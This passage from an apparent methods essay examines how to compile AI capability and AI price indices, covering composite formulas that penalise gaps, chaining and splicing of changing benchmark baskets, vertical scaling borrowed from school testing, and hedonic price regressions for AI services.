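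That differs from the zero in the earlier table, where the slowest field blocks all growth, because this worker can spend the time saved on visual work. When the growth factors are speeds and people can move their time between fields, the correct exponent is σ − 1 instead of (σ − 1)/σ. Jones and Tonetti use the same exponent to combine the productivity of machines on different tasks. With this exponent, growth at σ = 0.3 with the wage weights is 48% instead of 27%. So a compiler who borrows a value of σ from economics must also decide whether the growth factors describe speeds or fixed amounts of work.

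### AI composites that penalize gaps

Some AI researchers use a formula other than the arithmetic mean. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes an index of ten abilities, including planning, memory, tool use and self-revision. The index is a weighted geometric mean in which self-revision has a weight of 1.5, physical action 0.5 and most other abilities 1. An improvement in a weak ability raises the index more than an equal improvement in a strong one with the same weight, and a zero on any ability makes the whole index zero.

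The last property causes trouble for growth rates. Chojecki's level for ordinary AI agents specifies a self-revision score of zero. Such an agent has an index of zero however well it plans or uses tools, and percentage growth from zero is undefined.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) compares formulas on the same data. It uses scores from a proposed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that rates models against a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as mathematics, memory and vision, and takes the arithmetic mean. Fourati recalculates the results using averages from the same family as the constant-elasticity formula, in which the exponent sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses.

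| Average | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7 | 24 |

The arithmetic mean more than doubles, while the harmonic mean rounds to zero for both models. GPT-5 scored zero in one of the ten areas, storing new information in long-term memory. Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth so that the geometric mean doesn't become zero. Raising that floor to 1% would multiply GPT-5's geometric mean by about 2.5, from 16 to about 40.

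The growth figure is even more sensitive because GPT-4 scored zero in four areas. The same change in the floor would raise its average much more than GPT-5's and divide the growth factor between the two models by about 16. The growth rate would then depend mainly on a tiny number added to handle zero scores. The geometric mean is safe to use for scores only if even the weakest model gets something right on every test.

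Fourati prefers to average the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives the combined measure in the last row. This avoids both extremes, but averaging over several assumptions doesn't show which one is right. Fourati points out that GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that these scores are closer to its 24% than to its 58%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to match.

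If scores don't share a scale, no choice of σ can fix that. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes whether scores share a scale from whether the trade-offs between them are acceptable.

The purpose of the index can also rule out a formula that penalizes gaps. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, since damaging one link can break a chain. A model that is superhuman at programming could help someone attack the financial system even if it can't read a chart. Someone tracking that danger would want to follow the field where AI is strongest, which grew by 300% in the three-field example.

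## Linking the series when the tests change

A compiler can compare two years using one basket, but a ten-year series usually needs more than one, because people stop buying film cameras and start buying phones, and AI models reach 95% on tests that once separated them well. The compiler then has to introduce new weights or tests and join the new figures to the old ones.

### Why old weights go stale

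Suppose the same thing now happens every year in the economy of bread and computers. People buy 100 loaves at $1 each, and they buy four times as many computers as the year before at a quarter of the previous price. They always spend half their money on bread and half on computers.

| | Growth at first-year prices | Growth by the Fisher index, using the prices of the two years compared |
|---|---|---|
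| Year 1 to year 2 | 150% | 100% |
| Year 2 to year 3 | 240% | 100% |
| Year 3 to year 4 | 282% | 100% |

The economy changes in the same way each year, but its growth seems to speed up when measured at first-year prices. In the fourth year a computer still counts as $10 of output, although it sells for 16 cents. Computers therefore make up 98% of measured output, and the total grows almost as fast as the number of computers.

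Until 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, featured a measure of real GDP that valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. BEA acknowledged that this overstated growth after the base year and understated it before. Steindel, in *Chain-weighting*, points mainly to the steep fall in computer prices as the cause. Whelan, a Federal Reserve economist, showed how large the distortion could become by calculating US GDP growth in 1998 with four different base years.

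| Prices used | Growth of real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Moving the base year forward every few years gives weights that suit the recent past but distort the distant past, so each move lowers growth rates that people have already used in speeches and research. Some countries instead keep the old growth rates and attach a new fixed-weight series to the end of the old one. BEA thought this better than a single base year, but noted that each segment still had the usual bias of a Laspeyres index.

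### Chaining

Chaining extends this idea by changing the weights in every period. The compiler calculates growth from year 1 to year 2 using the prices of those two years, then growth from year 2 to year 3 using the prices of years 2 and 3, and multiplies the results. In the table above, three years of 100% growth give 2 × 2 × 2, or an eightfold rise. The US accounts adopted this method in 1996, using the Fisher formula for each link. When BEA previewed the change, it identified a quarter in which the old measure showed growth and the chained measure showed a decline.

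Chaining also makes the choice of formula matter less when prices keep moving in the same direction. Between years 1 and 3, a direct Laspeyres index of bread and computers rises by a factor of 8.5 and a direct Paasche index by a factor of 1.9. Chaining through year 2 changes these factors to 6.3 and 2.6.

One drawback is that the parts no longer add up to the total. Suppose the accounts state everything in the dollars of year 1, when people spent $100 on bread and $100 on computers. By year 2, bread is still $100 and computers have quadrupled to $400. Total output has doubled by the Fisher index, from $200 to $400, but the parts add up to $500. Dividing each part by the total would make computers 100% of output and bread another 25%. Growth rates are still valid, but shares have to be calculated from current spending.

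The other cost, chain drift, appears when prices bounce. Suppose two brands of coffee cost $1 a pack and shoppers buy 10 packs of each. One brand then goes on sale at 50 cents, and shoppers buy 30 packs of it and 5 of the other. Afterwards the price returns to $1. The chained Laspeyres price index has two links:

into the sale: (0.5 × 10 + 1 × 10) / (1 × 10 + 1 × 10) = 15/20 = 0.75

out of the sale: (1 × 30 + 1 × 5) / (0.5 × 30 + 1 × 5) = 35/20 = 1.75

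Their product is 1.31. Every price is back where it started, but the index has risen by 31%, because the price cut was weighted by 10 packs and the price rise by 30. Each further sale like this would raise the index another 31%, so after ten it would be about fifteen times its correct level.

The Fisher index does better. If shoppers go back to buying 10 packs of each brand, it returns exactly to 1. But people who stocked up during the sale still have coffee at home. If in the next period they buy only 2 packs of the brand that was on sale and 10 of the other, the chained Fisher index is 0.90, and it stays there when their shopping returns to normal.

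Chaining works well for prices that trend, as computer prices did, but poorly for prices that go up and down, because the index drifts. AI capabilities mostly move in one direction, so this form of drift is a minor worry for an AI index. Linking the old and new tests is a bigger problem, because the index maker has to run the same models on both, whereas a statistical office can price the old and new baskets in the same month.

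### From version 3 to version 5

Artificial Analysis revised the basket of its Intelligence Index five times between January and October 2026. The weights below are for agentic or knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, in that order. The lists of tests come from the index's published version history.

| Version | Dropped | Added | Weights (%) | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50 |
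| 4.1, June | IFBench, τ²-Bench Telecom | τ³-Banking | 34, 24, 24, 18 | 60 |
| 4.2 and 4.3, September | GPQA Diamond, τ³-Banking | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA | 30, 20, 20, 30 | 53 |
| 5.0, October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 58 |

The top score on version 3, which ran from September to December 2025, had reached 73, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Version 4.0 replaced tests of knowledge, programming puzzles and competition mathematics, which the best models had largely mastered, with harder ones, and the top score fell to 50, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It climbed to 63 by August, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led, and dropped to 53 in September although better models had come out. Treating 73 and 58 as points on one line would wrongly suggest that AI got about a fifth worse in a year.

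Some of the falls in scores come from tests that changed but kept their names. Terminal-Bench went through three versions in 2026. For version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) took the 70 research-level physics questions of CritPt v2 and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 25 of the others scores 79% on the full set and 63% on the harder one. The harder set separates strong models better, as intended, but its scores can't be compared with those on the old set.

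A series can have a break even if its list of tests stays the same. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis updated one test and replaced the language models that grade three others. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. For comparison, the best two models on sale when Artificial Analysis launched version 4.1 in June were one point apart.

Artificial Analysis says it held back updates to keep its index stable through several major model launches, but gave in when models were improving too quickly in late summer. I think updating was reasonable for a leaderboard, because a buyer choosing among this month's models needs tests hard enough for those models to fail.

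### Splicing needs a rule

Economists call joining an old series to a new one splicing. They scale the new series by a ratio so that it matches the old one in the period both cover. This method is uncontroversial for price indices, which have a true zero.

Suppose a model scores 60 on an old AI index and 40 on the new one, and its successor, which was never run on the old tests, scores 50 on the new one. The successor's estimated score on the old scale depends on how the two indexes are linked. Linking by ratio gives 75, because 50 is 1.25 times 40. Linking by difference gives 70, because 50 is 10 points above 40. If the scores are percentages, a compiler could also carry over the gain in log-odds, which gives 69.

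The successor has therefore improved by 25%, 17% or 15%, depending on the linking rule, and we can't tell from the data which figure is right. The results differ more at higher scores. If the successor scored 70 on the new index, its linked score would be 105 by ratio, which is above the maximum, 90 by difference and 84 by log-odds.

The choice of linking model can matter more than the rule. Artificial Analysis scored the same three models on version 4.1 in July 2026 and on version 4.3 in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3. The last two columns show where each link would put that score on the old scale.

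| Linking model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Astra by ratio | Astra by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 63.6 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 66.5 | 65 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | 68.7 | 66 |

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the three on the old tests, with 60. Astra is 5% ahead of that score in one corner of the table and 14% ahead in another, though each figure uses published scores and a defensible method. With a single linking model, that model's particular strengths affect the conversion between the two scales. Averaging over many linking models is better, provided they cover the range of capability in which the series will be used.

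The change from version 4.3 to version 5 shows why the range matters. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both, using the version 4.3.2 score that Artificial Analysis listed in October. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, though some of that rise may come from the refitted ratings in version 4.3.2. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), fell from 44 to 32. The new tests spread the models out, so the compiler can't convert old scores to new ones by adding or multiplying by a single number. The conversion needs a curve, fitted to the models scored on both versions.

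There may not be many models with scores on both versions. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs, matched 87 of them to pages on the Artificial Analysis site and found that only 15 had a version 5 total on November 2, 2026. The gallery keeps the old and new scores in separate fields. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard, stopped using the index in November because only the newest models had been re-scored for version 5, so the index could no longer show the race from 2023. Re-scoring costs money, and the October run of Claude Opus 5.5 alone cost about $8,700.

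Artificial Analysis now publishes a second figure for tracking trends. The Progress Index, launched with version 5, uses item response theory to compare models released years apart on one scale. The Intelligence Index remains the figure for comparing current models. This split is sensible, and it means that a yearly growth figure calculated from old and new Intelligence Index scores uses the wrong series.

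### Links through shared tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits all its models and 41 benchmarks together, so it never has to switch from one version to the next. Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks' scales. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, each benchmark's difficulty is estimated from these overlapping results, not set by hand.

In Epoch AI's equation, the log-odds of a score equal the benchmark's slope times the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. An example with three models and two benchmarks, one old and one new, shows how the overlap works. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

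| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 50% | never took it |
| Middle model | 90% | 50% |
| Late model | never took it | 75% |

The early model scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. The middle model scores 90% on the old benchmark, which is log-odds of 2.2 and puts it 22 points above the early model. It scores 50% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is also 22 points above the old one's. The late model scores 75% on the new benchmark, which is log-odds of 1.1 and puts it 11 points above the middle model. The late model is therefore 33 points above the early one, although they share no test.

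The comparison between the early and late models depends on the middle model. If it had scored 95% on the old benchmark instead of 90%, its log-odds there would be 2.9, and the gap between the early and late models would be 40 points instead of 33. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, those extra 7 points are half a year of progress, all from one model doing slightly better on a test it had nearly mastered. The middle model might have scored higher because its developers trained it on similar questions, or because the questions had leaked into its training data. *The Price of Intelligence* found that dropping benchmarks with suspected leaks hardly changes the order of the models but does change the distances between them.

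With dozens of benchmarks and many models, the series doesn't depend heavily on any single link. Links between older benchmarks are weaker than recent ones, though, because many of the older scores were reported by developers, who may choose which results to publish. Epoch AI counters this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable.

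Epoch AI fixes the zero and the size of a point by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If x is a model's capability on the raw scale of the fit, its published score is

130 + 20 × (x − x of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (x of GPT-5 − x of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Points per year depend on the estimated distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which is the denominator of the scale. If new results led the fit to place GPT-5 closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5% of the distance between them, every other gap on the scale would grow by about 5%. The yearly rate of progress would grow by the same proportion, even for years in which no other estimate had changed. The ratio between the rates in two periods would stay the same, which is one more reason to prefer such ratios to the raw slope.

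Because Epoch AI fits everything at once, adding new results can shift old scores, even for models with no new data. Price statisticians face the same trade-off. Multilateral indices, which compare all the periods in a window together, avoid chain drift, but each new month can change the figures for earlier months. Statistical offices dislike revising a consumer price index because wages and pensions depend on it. Revising a research index does less harm. People who cite the ECI should still record the date on which they took the figures, because a growth rate calculated from a score copied last year and one copied today can mix two scales.

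In 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian model, which assigns each unknown a range of values with probabilities attached. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty as a main reason. Those estimates show how precise the links are if the model's equation is right, but they can't include the chance that the new tests measure something different from the old ones.

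### Vertical scaling in schools

School testing has dealt with changing questions for decades, and AI index makers have begun to borrow its methods. The blogger datamager built an index modeled on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and found that the best available model's score had risen by nearly 1,900 points in three and a half years. The SAT's design is attractive because its questions change every year but, according to datamager, a score from 2015 remains comparable to one from 2025.

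Comparing AI indexes to the SAT makes them look better than they are. The SAT's makers write each new set of questions to the same plan and aim for the same difficulty, so the statistical adjustment between sets, called equating, only has to correct small differences. When the plan changed in 2016, the maximum score went from 2,400 points to 1,600, and colleges needed conversion tables to compare old scores with new ones.

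New AI tests are deliberately harder and cover new kinds of work, so linking them is much closer to what testers call vertical scaling. A school system may want to put its tests for ages 8 to 14 on one scale to measure how much each child learns. An 8-year-old and a 14-year-old can't sensibly take the same test, so pupils in neighboring years answer some of the same questions. Those questions link each year's test to the next, much as the middle model links the old benchmark to the new one.

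Testing specialists know this method is fragile, partly because the subject changes along the scale. Mathematics is mostly arithmetic at age 8 and includes algebra at 14, so a child who gains 40 points at each age has improved at different things. The early benchmarks in AI indexes were mostly short questions with one right answer, while the newer ones require a model to change real software or work through hundreds of business files. Scores from models that took both kinds can be used to link them statistically, even if they test different skills.

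Different scaling methods can also produce different shapes of growth. In the 1980s American researchers compared two standard methods and found that one showed the gap between strong and weak pupils widening as they moved through school, while the other showed it narrowing. Most vertical scales show children gaining less each year as they get older. Some of that slowdown is probably real, but the scale could produce it too, and the test results alone can't separate the two causes. A claim that AI progress has sped up or slowed down has the same weakness if the basket changed from exam questions to long tasks in the same period.

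Errors in the links also compound. If each link overstates progress by 5%, a series with five links overstates it by 28%. Random errors partly cancel, but errors with a common cause don't. If developers regularly tune their models to the current tests, the linking models will score too high on the old test each time. The new test will then look harder than it is, and later models will get credit for progress that never happened.

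In the best-known linking error, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils, reported a fall in reading scores between 1984 and 1986 that was too large to believe, especially at ages 9 and 17. The linking questions were the same in both years, but the testers had rearranged the booklets and altered the timing, and later experiments traced much of the fall to those small changes. Artificial Analysis made a comparable change to Terminal-Bench in September 2026, when it replaced both the tasks and the harness, the program through which a model issues its commands.

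Since then the survey's staff have tested format changes by giving the old and new versions to comparable groups of pupils in the same year. For an AI index, that would mean running perhaps twenty models, weak and strong, from several companies, on both versions before retiring the old one. Even if each model cost as much to run as Claude Opus 5.5 did in October, scoring all twenty on the new version would cost about $175,000.

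## Adjusting for quality and for new abilities

Running the same models on two tests can link the tests' scales, but it doesn't show how much a step up the scale is worth. Price statisticians face a similar problem whenever a product improves. If a laptop costs $1,000 both this year and next, and next year's is twice as fast, the price of a laptop hasn't changed but the price of computing has fallen. AI companies publish their prices, so someone building an index can try the statisticians' methods on AI services. If this works, the resulting growth rate would make sense as a percentage, unlike growth in an index like the ECI.

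### Matching and regression

A matched-model index follows only the products on sale in both periods. The compiler averages their price relatives. Nobody has to judge quality, because the compiler compares each product with itself. But a new product has no earlier price to match, so its arrival can't move the index.

Suppose a company releases two computers a year.

| | Slower machine | Faster machine |
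|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Speed 1, $1,000 | Speed 2, $1,500 |
| Year 2 | Speed 2, $1,000 | Speed 4, $1,500 |

In year 2 the shops still have some of last year's speed-2 machines. If the company cuts their price from $1,500 to $1,000, to match the new machine of the same speed, the matched-model index falls by 33%. That is correct, because $1,000 now buys what used to cost $1,500. If the company keeps the old price until they sell out, the index does not change.

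With a hedonic index, the compiler puts a price on quality itself. The method starts from the prices and characteristics of the machines released each year, and fits one equation to all of them:

ln(price) = α + β × quality + δ

Here α is a constant, and β measures how much more a better machine costs than a worse one in the same year. The last term, δ, takes a separate value each year. It shows how far prices have moved since the first year for machines of equal quality. Subtracting one year's averages from the next year's gives

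change in δ = change in average ln(price) − β × change in average quality

In the example, each doubling of speed raises the price by half, so β is ln 1.5, or 0.405, per doubling. The average price is the same in both years and every machine is twice as fast, so δ falls by 0.405. Exponentiating −0.405 gives 0.67, a 33% fall in the quality-adjusted price, whatever the company did with its old stock.

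The US national accounts first used this method for computers. Until 1985, BEA assumed that computer prices never changed, because it had no better measure. It then adopted hedonic indices, developed with IBM, that adjusted processor prices for speed and memory. These indices showed processor prices falling about 19% a year between 1972 and 1984, roughly twice as fast as in a matched-model index. *The Price of Intelligence* recounts how a matched-model index later understated the fall in microprocessor prices too, once the list prices of older chips stopped changing much.

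### Goods with no earlier price

A regression can estimate the price of a faster computer because slower ones were already on sale. It helps less with a product that has no predecessor. In 1940 the British economist John Hicks proposed treating such a product as if it had always been on sale, at a price just high enough that nobody bought it. Economists call this the reservation price. The product's arrival then counts as a fall from the reservation price to the actual one.

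Suppose a new cereal sells 1,000 boxes at $3, and sales would fall in a straight line to zero as the price rose to $6. The most eager buyer would have paid almost $6 and the least eager only $3, so buyers gain an average of $1.50 a box, or $1,500 in all. A price index that starts tracking the cereal at $3 leaves out this gain.

The $6 is hard to find because nobody sees a price at which sales are zero. In the 1990s the American economist Jerry Hausman estimated such a price for Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, a new version of an old breakfast cereal. He estimated a demand curve from supermarket checkout data and extended it upwards until sales fell to zero. This gave a reservation price of about twice the shelf price and a gain to buyers of about $78 million a year. He calculated that, if other new brands were similar, the consumer price index for cereal was 20% to 25% too high.

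Many economists found that hard to believe of a flavored Cheerio. Timothy Bresnahan criticized the estimate. Hausman had assumed that price movements shared by several cities came from changes in cost, and he used them to estimate how buyers responded to price. But a national advertising campaign would also move prices everywhere at once, by changing demand. Small errors in the estimated response matter because the reservation price lies far above any price in the data.

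### The price of light

William Nordhaus, also in the 1990s, avoided using demand curves by pricing light itself instead of lamps. His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much light as an old 75-watt bulb gives in an hour. For ancient lighting, he burned wood in a fireplace and sesame oil in a Roman lamp and measured the light with a meter.

By his estimates, a Babylonian had to work more than 40 hours to earn 1,000 lumen-hours from an oil lamp. A worker needed a little over five hours with tallow candles in 1800, and less than half a second with a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992. The price of that much light fell from about 40 cents in 1800 to an eighth of a cent in 1992, a factor of more than 300.

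A conventional price index for lighting would have risen three- to fivefold over the same period. Price compilers followed the prices of candles, then of kerosene, gas and electricity, and linked in each new source without adjusting for the extra light it gave per dollar. Nordhaus concluded that the conventional method overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600. A factor of 1,000 over 192 years is an error of about 3.6% a year, small enough to go unnoticed in any single year.

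Light suits this method unusually well because a lumen-hour is the same from a candle as from a bulb, and a meter can measure it. No such meter exists for intelligence, so pricing it requires a capability scale.

### A price index for AI services

For *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers of text and code services. Most come from old copies of price pages in the Internet Archive. Each price blends the charges for a million input tokens and a million output tokens, with input counting three times as much.

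To measure capability, Zhu fitted 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks, using an equation like the one behind the ECI. The fit gives each model a capability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Ten anchor benchmarks keep the scale consistent over time. Each has at least ten scores from models on either side of July 1, 2024, and still separates recent models. Zhu fits the anchors first, then keeps their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else, so that a new benchmark with few scores can't distort the scale.

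The last step joins the two sets of data for the 500 models that have both a price and a capability estimate:

ln(price per token) = α + βθ + δ

The δ for each month gives the price index. Zhu fits the equation to 13 months at a time and splices together the latest monthly change from each fit, which allows β to change over time. The capability scale's arbitrary zero and unit do not affect the index. Adding 10 to every θ changes only α, and doubling every θ only halves β.

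From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7%. The quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51, or about 40%. The 95% interval for that figure runs from 0.11 to 0.89, which means a yearly fall of anywhere between 10% and 59%. The average list price of the models on sale actually rose slightly, and the formula from the computer example shows where the fall came from:

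0.07 (rise in average price) − 0.58 (rise in capability, valued at β) = −0.51

New models came out at roughly the prices of the weaker models they replaced, while the weaker ones kept their old prices. The same thing happened with the computers that stayed in the shop at last year's price.

Half of the fall came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini first appeared in the data, and September 2025, when small versions of GPT-5 did. Models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.002 in either month. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval of −0.19 to +0.28. The rate of 40% a year therefore combines a year in which the index fell with a flat half-year, and is a poor basis for a forecast.

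An earlier version of the study gave 0.73 a year because it ran to August 2026. For that month only, Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index fell sharply, although the typical model priced in both July and August had not changed its price. The fall came from the change of source rather than from cheaper AI, so the current version stops in July.

Zhu had only list prices, so the index leaves out discounts to large customers. It also counts every listing equally, because nobody publishes sales figures for the whole period. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, weighting by tokens sold increased the rate of decline from 1.94 to 3.07 a year. Both rates are far above the main estimate because they cover one year and one marketplace, but the difference between them suggests that buyers moved towards models whose quality-adjusted price was falling fastest.

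### Three ways of handling uncertain capability

Every θ is an estimate, and some are much better than others. Zhu reports the index under three treatments of this error.

The main treatment of uncertainty in θ, which Zhu chose before seeing the results, draws 20 possible values of θ for each model from the range that its scores allow. It runs the regression on each set of draws and combines the results. The draws ignore the model's price, so they weaken the estimated link between price and capability and make β too small, typically about 61% of what it would otherwise be. The second treatment, regression calibration, pulls each uncertain estimate towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month. The third treats every estimate as exact. Zhu does not know which is right for these data.

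| Yearly fall in price, in logs | All ten anchors | Without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws (main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |
| Matched-model index | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The central estimate is about 5 to 12 times the matched-model figure in every cell. But the choice of anchors matters at least as much as the treatment of error.

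### Leaked tests

A benchmark's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, which AI researchers call contamination. The model then scores better on that benchmark than it would on fresh questions of the same kind.

School testers look for problems of this sort by comparing pupils of equal overall ability from two groups. If one group does better on a particular question, the question measures something besides ability. Zhu planned to run the same check on models released before and after each anchor benchmark came out, since only the later ones could have trained on it. Seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so for them there was no earlier group to compare.

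The fallback was to compare models by year of release. Six of the nine anchors with enough data behaved differently for models of equal capability from different years: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Most of these are familiar tests of knowledge and reasoning from before 2022. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would other differences between models from different years. Developers also reported 40% of the scores on the ten anchors themselves, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

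When Zhu refitted the scale without the six, the models came out in almost exactly the same order (the rank correlation is 0.998, where 1 means identical order). But the yearly fall in the price index shrank by 0.51 when Zhu took the estimates as exact, by 0.40 with regression calibration, and by 0.17 with the random draws, though the interval for that last change includes zero.

### Same order, different distances

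A price index can halve even when the ranking of models it is based on stays the same. Suppose a company sells a small model at $1 per million tokens and a large one at $2, and a year later replaces both with better models at the same prices. Two researchers each rate all four models, using different scales.

| | Small, year 1 | Large, year 1 | Small, year 2 | Large, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
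| Price | $1 | $2 | $1 | $2 |
| Scale A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Scale B | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both scales rank the models in the same order and put the year's progress at 1.5 points for each size of model. They differ in the gap between small and large models. On scale A, buyers pay twice as much for an extra half point, so 1.5 points are worth three doublings in price, and the price of a given capability has fallen to an eighth of its old level. On scale B, they pay twice as much for an extra full point, so the year's progress is worth one and a half doublings, and the price has fallen only to 35% of its old level.

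This is close to what happened with the real data. Removing the six anchors only changed the rise in average capability over the period from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, but it cut the typical β from 1.00 to 0.48. Leaked questions could explain the drop in β. A small model that has seen the answers scores nearly as well as a large one, which makes the gap between them look too narrow and each point of capability look too expensive. The data can't confirm this, and the four remaining anchors may have leaked as well.

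Published checks on capability scales rarely test more than how the scales rank models. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI, but Zhu notes that almost any competent measure of capability would pass such a test. A growth rate depends on the distances between scores, so anyone compiling an index should also recalculate the rate with groups of benchmarks left out.

### Why Epoch's figure is so much larger

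In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. That is 2.56 a year in natural logs, five times Zhu's main estimate.

The two figures measure different things. For each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, Epoch AI found the cheapest way to reach a fixed score at each date. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. This is Nordhaus's approach with a test score in place of a quantity of light, and it assumes that buyers always switch to the cheapest source. Zhu's index covers the whole price list, including the many models that are not the cheapest option for any buyer.

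Epoch AI's measure has one clear advantage over Zhu's index because it uses the cost of an answer rather than the cost of a token. If a new model scores higher because it writes five times as much before answering, at the same price per token, Zhu's method includes the higher capability but not the fivefold cost.

Its weakness is that the result depends on which score the compiler fixes. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so an average over recently reached scores will show a faster decline than one over older scores. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for different scores. Costs can also fall unevenly: according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath changed little for a long stretch and then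 dropped sharply in mid-2026. GPQA Diamond is one of Zhu's six suspect anchors, and if its questions have leaked, part of the 725-fold fall on that test comes from small models that were trained on them.

An index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lies between the two. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* estimates that quality-adjusted prices of text models fell by nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026, which works out at about 0.72 a year in logs. The index measures quality with a weighted average of benchmark results, as the OECD's *AIKoD data* explains, so it has the usual problem that scores can't exceed 100%.

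In the conference draft *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026), Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues doubt that hedonic regressions suit AI, because the characteristics that matter keep changing and progress often comes in leaps. They instead divide each model's token price by its ECI score. Launch prices fell by 24.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026, and by 38.5% a year after this adjustment.

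Their objection has some force, though a single capability score that the compiler keeps re-estimating handles change better than a fixed list of features would. But using such a score creates a worse problem, because the size of the quality adjustment depends on where the scale's zero is set. On Epoch AI's scale, a move from 130 to 150 between two models with the same price lowers the price per point by 13%. Epoch AI's method would also allow it to score the same two models at 30 and 50, and the price per point would then fall by 40%.

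### From prices to quantities

A compiler can calculate the growth in quantities as national accountants do, by dividing the growth in spending by a price index. Suppose spending on AI services triples in a year. With Zhu's main index, prices have fallen to e^−0.51, or 0.60, of their old level, so real AI services have risen to 3 / 0.60 = 5 times their old level. With the matched-model index, they have risen to 3 / 0.93, or 3.2 times.

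| Price index | Yearly fall, in logs | Growth in real AI services if spending triples |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model | 0.07 | 3.2 times |
| Zhu, main method, without six anchors | 0.34 | 4.2 times |
| Zhu, main method | 0.51 | 5.0 times |
| OECD, text models | 0.72 | 6.1 times |
| Zhu, estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 7.3 times |
| Cost of a fixed score (Epoch AI) | 2.56 | 39 times |

The indices cover different months, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last row would be right only if customers spent all their money on getting already attainable scores at the lowest possible cost, but much of the spending goes to newer, more expensive models.

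The table also shows what official statisticians could miss by continuing to use matched models. The US consumer price index currently uses matched models for software, with no hedonic adjustment, although an official inquiry in the 1990s found that quality change and new products were the index's largest source of error.

If twice as many firms subscribe to the same models, real AI services double but capability doesn't change. To measure growth in capability, a compiler can use the quality term in Zhu's formula, 0.58 a year, which values the improvement in the average model on sale at the extra price that better models command. Exponentiating gives growth of 79% a year. This means that the later selection of models would cost 79% more at an unchanged price list, an interpretation that no composite score has.

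I would not put this figure in a headline, attractive as it is, because the different treatments and anchor sets give quality terms from 0.41 to 0.96, or growth of 51% to 161% a year. The result also depends on which period's prices are used. β fell from 0.80 in the first 13-month window to 0.44 in the last, because extra capability became cheaper. Average capability rose by about 0.97 standard deviations a year, which is growth of about 118% at the early β and about 53% at the late one. This is the same effect as in Gerschenkron's tractor example, and it appears here in price data that cover only 31 months.

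Prices also can't fix a bad scale. The market supplies β, but θ still comes from benchmarks, which have gaps in coverage and questions that leak into training data. The price-based figure's advantage over a composite is a unit that people understand.

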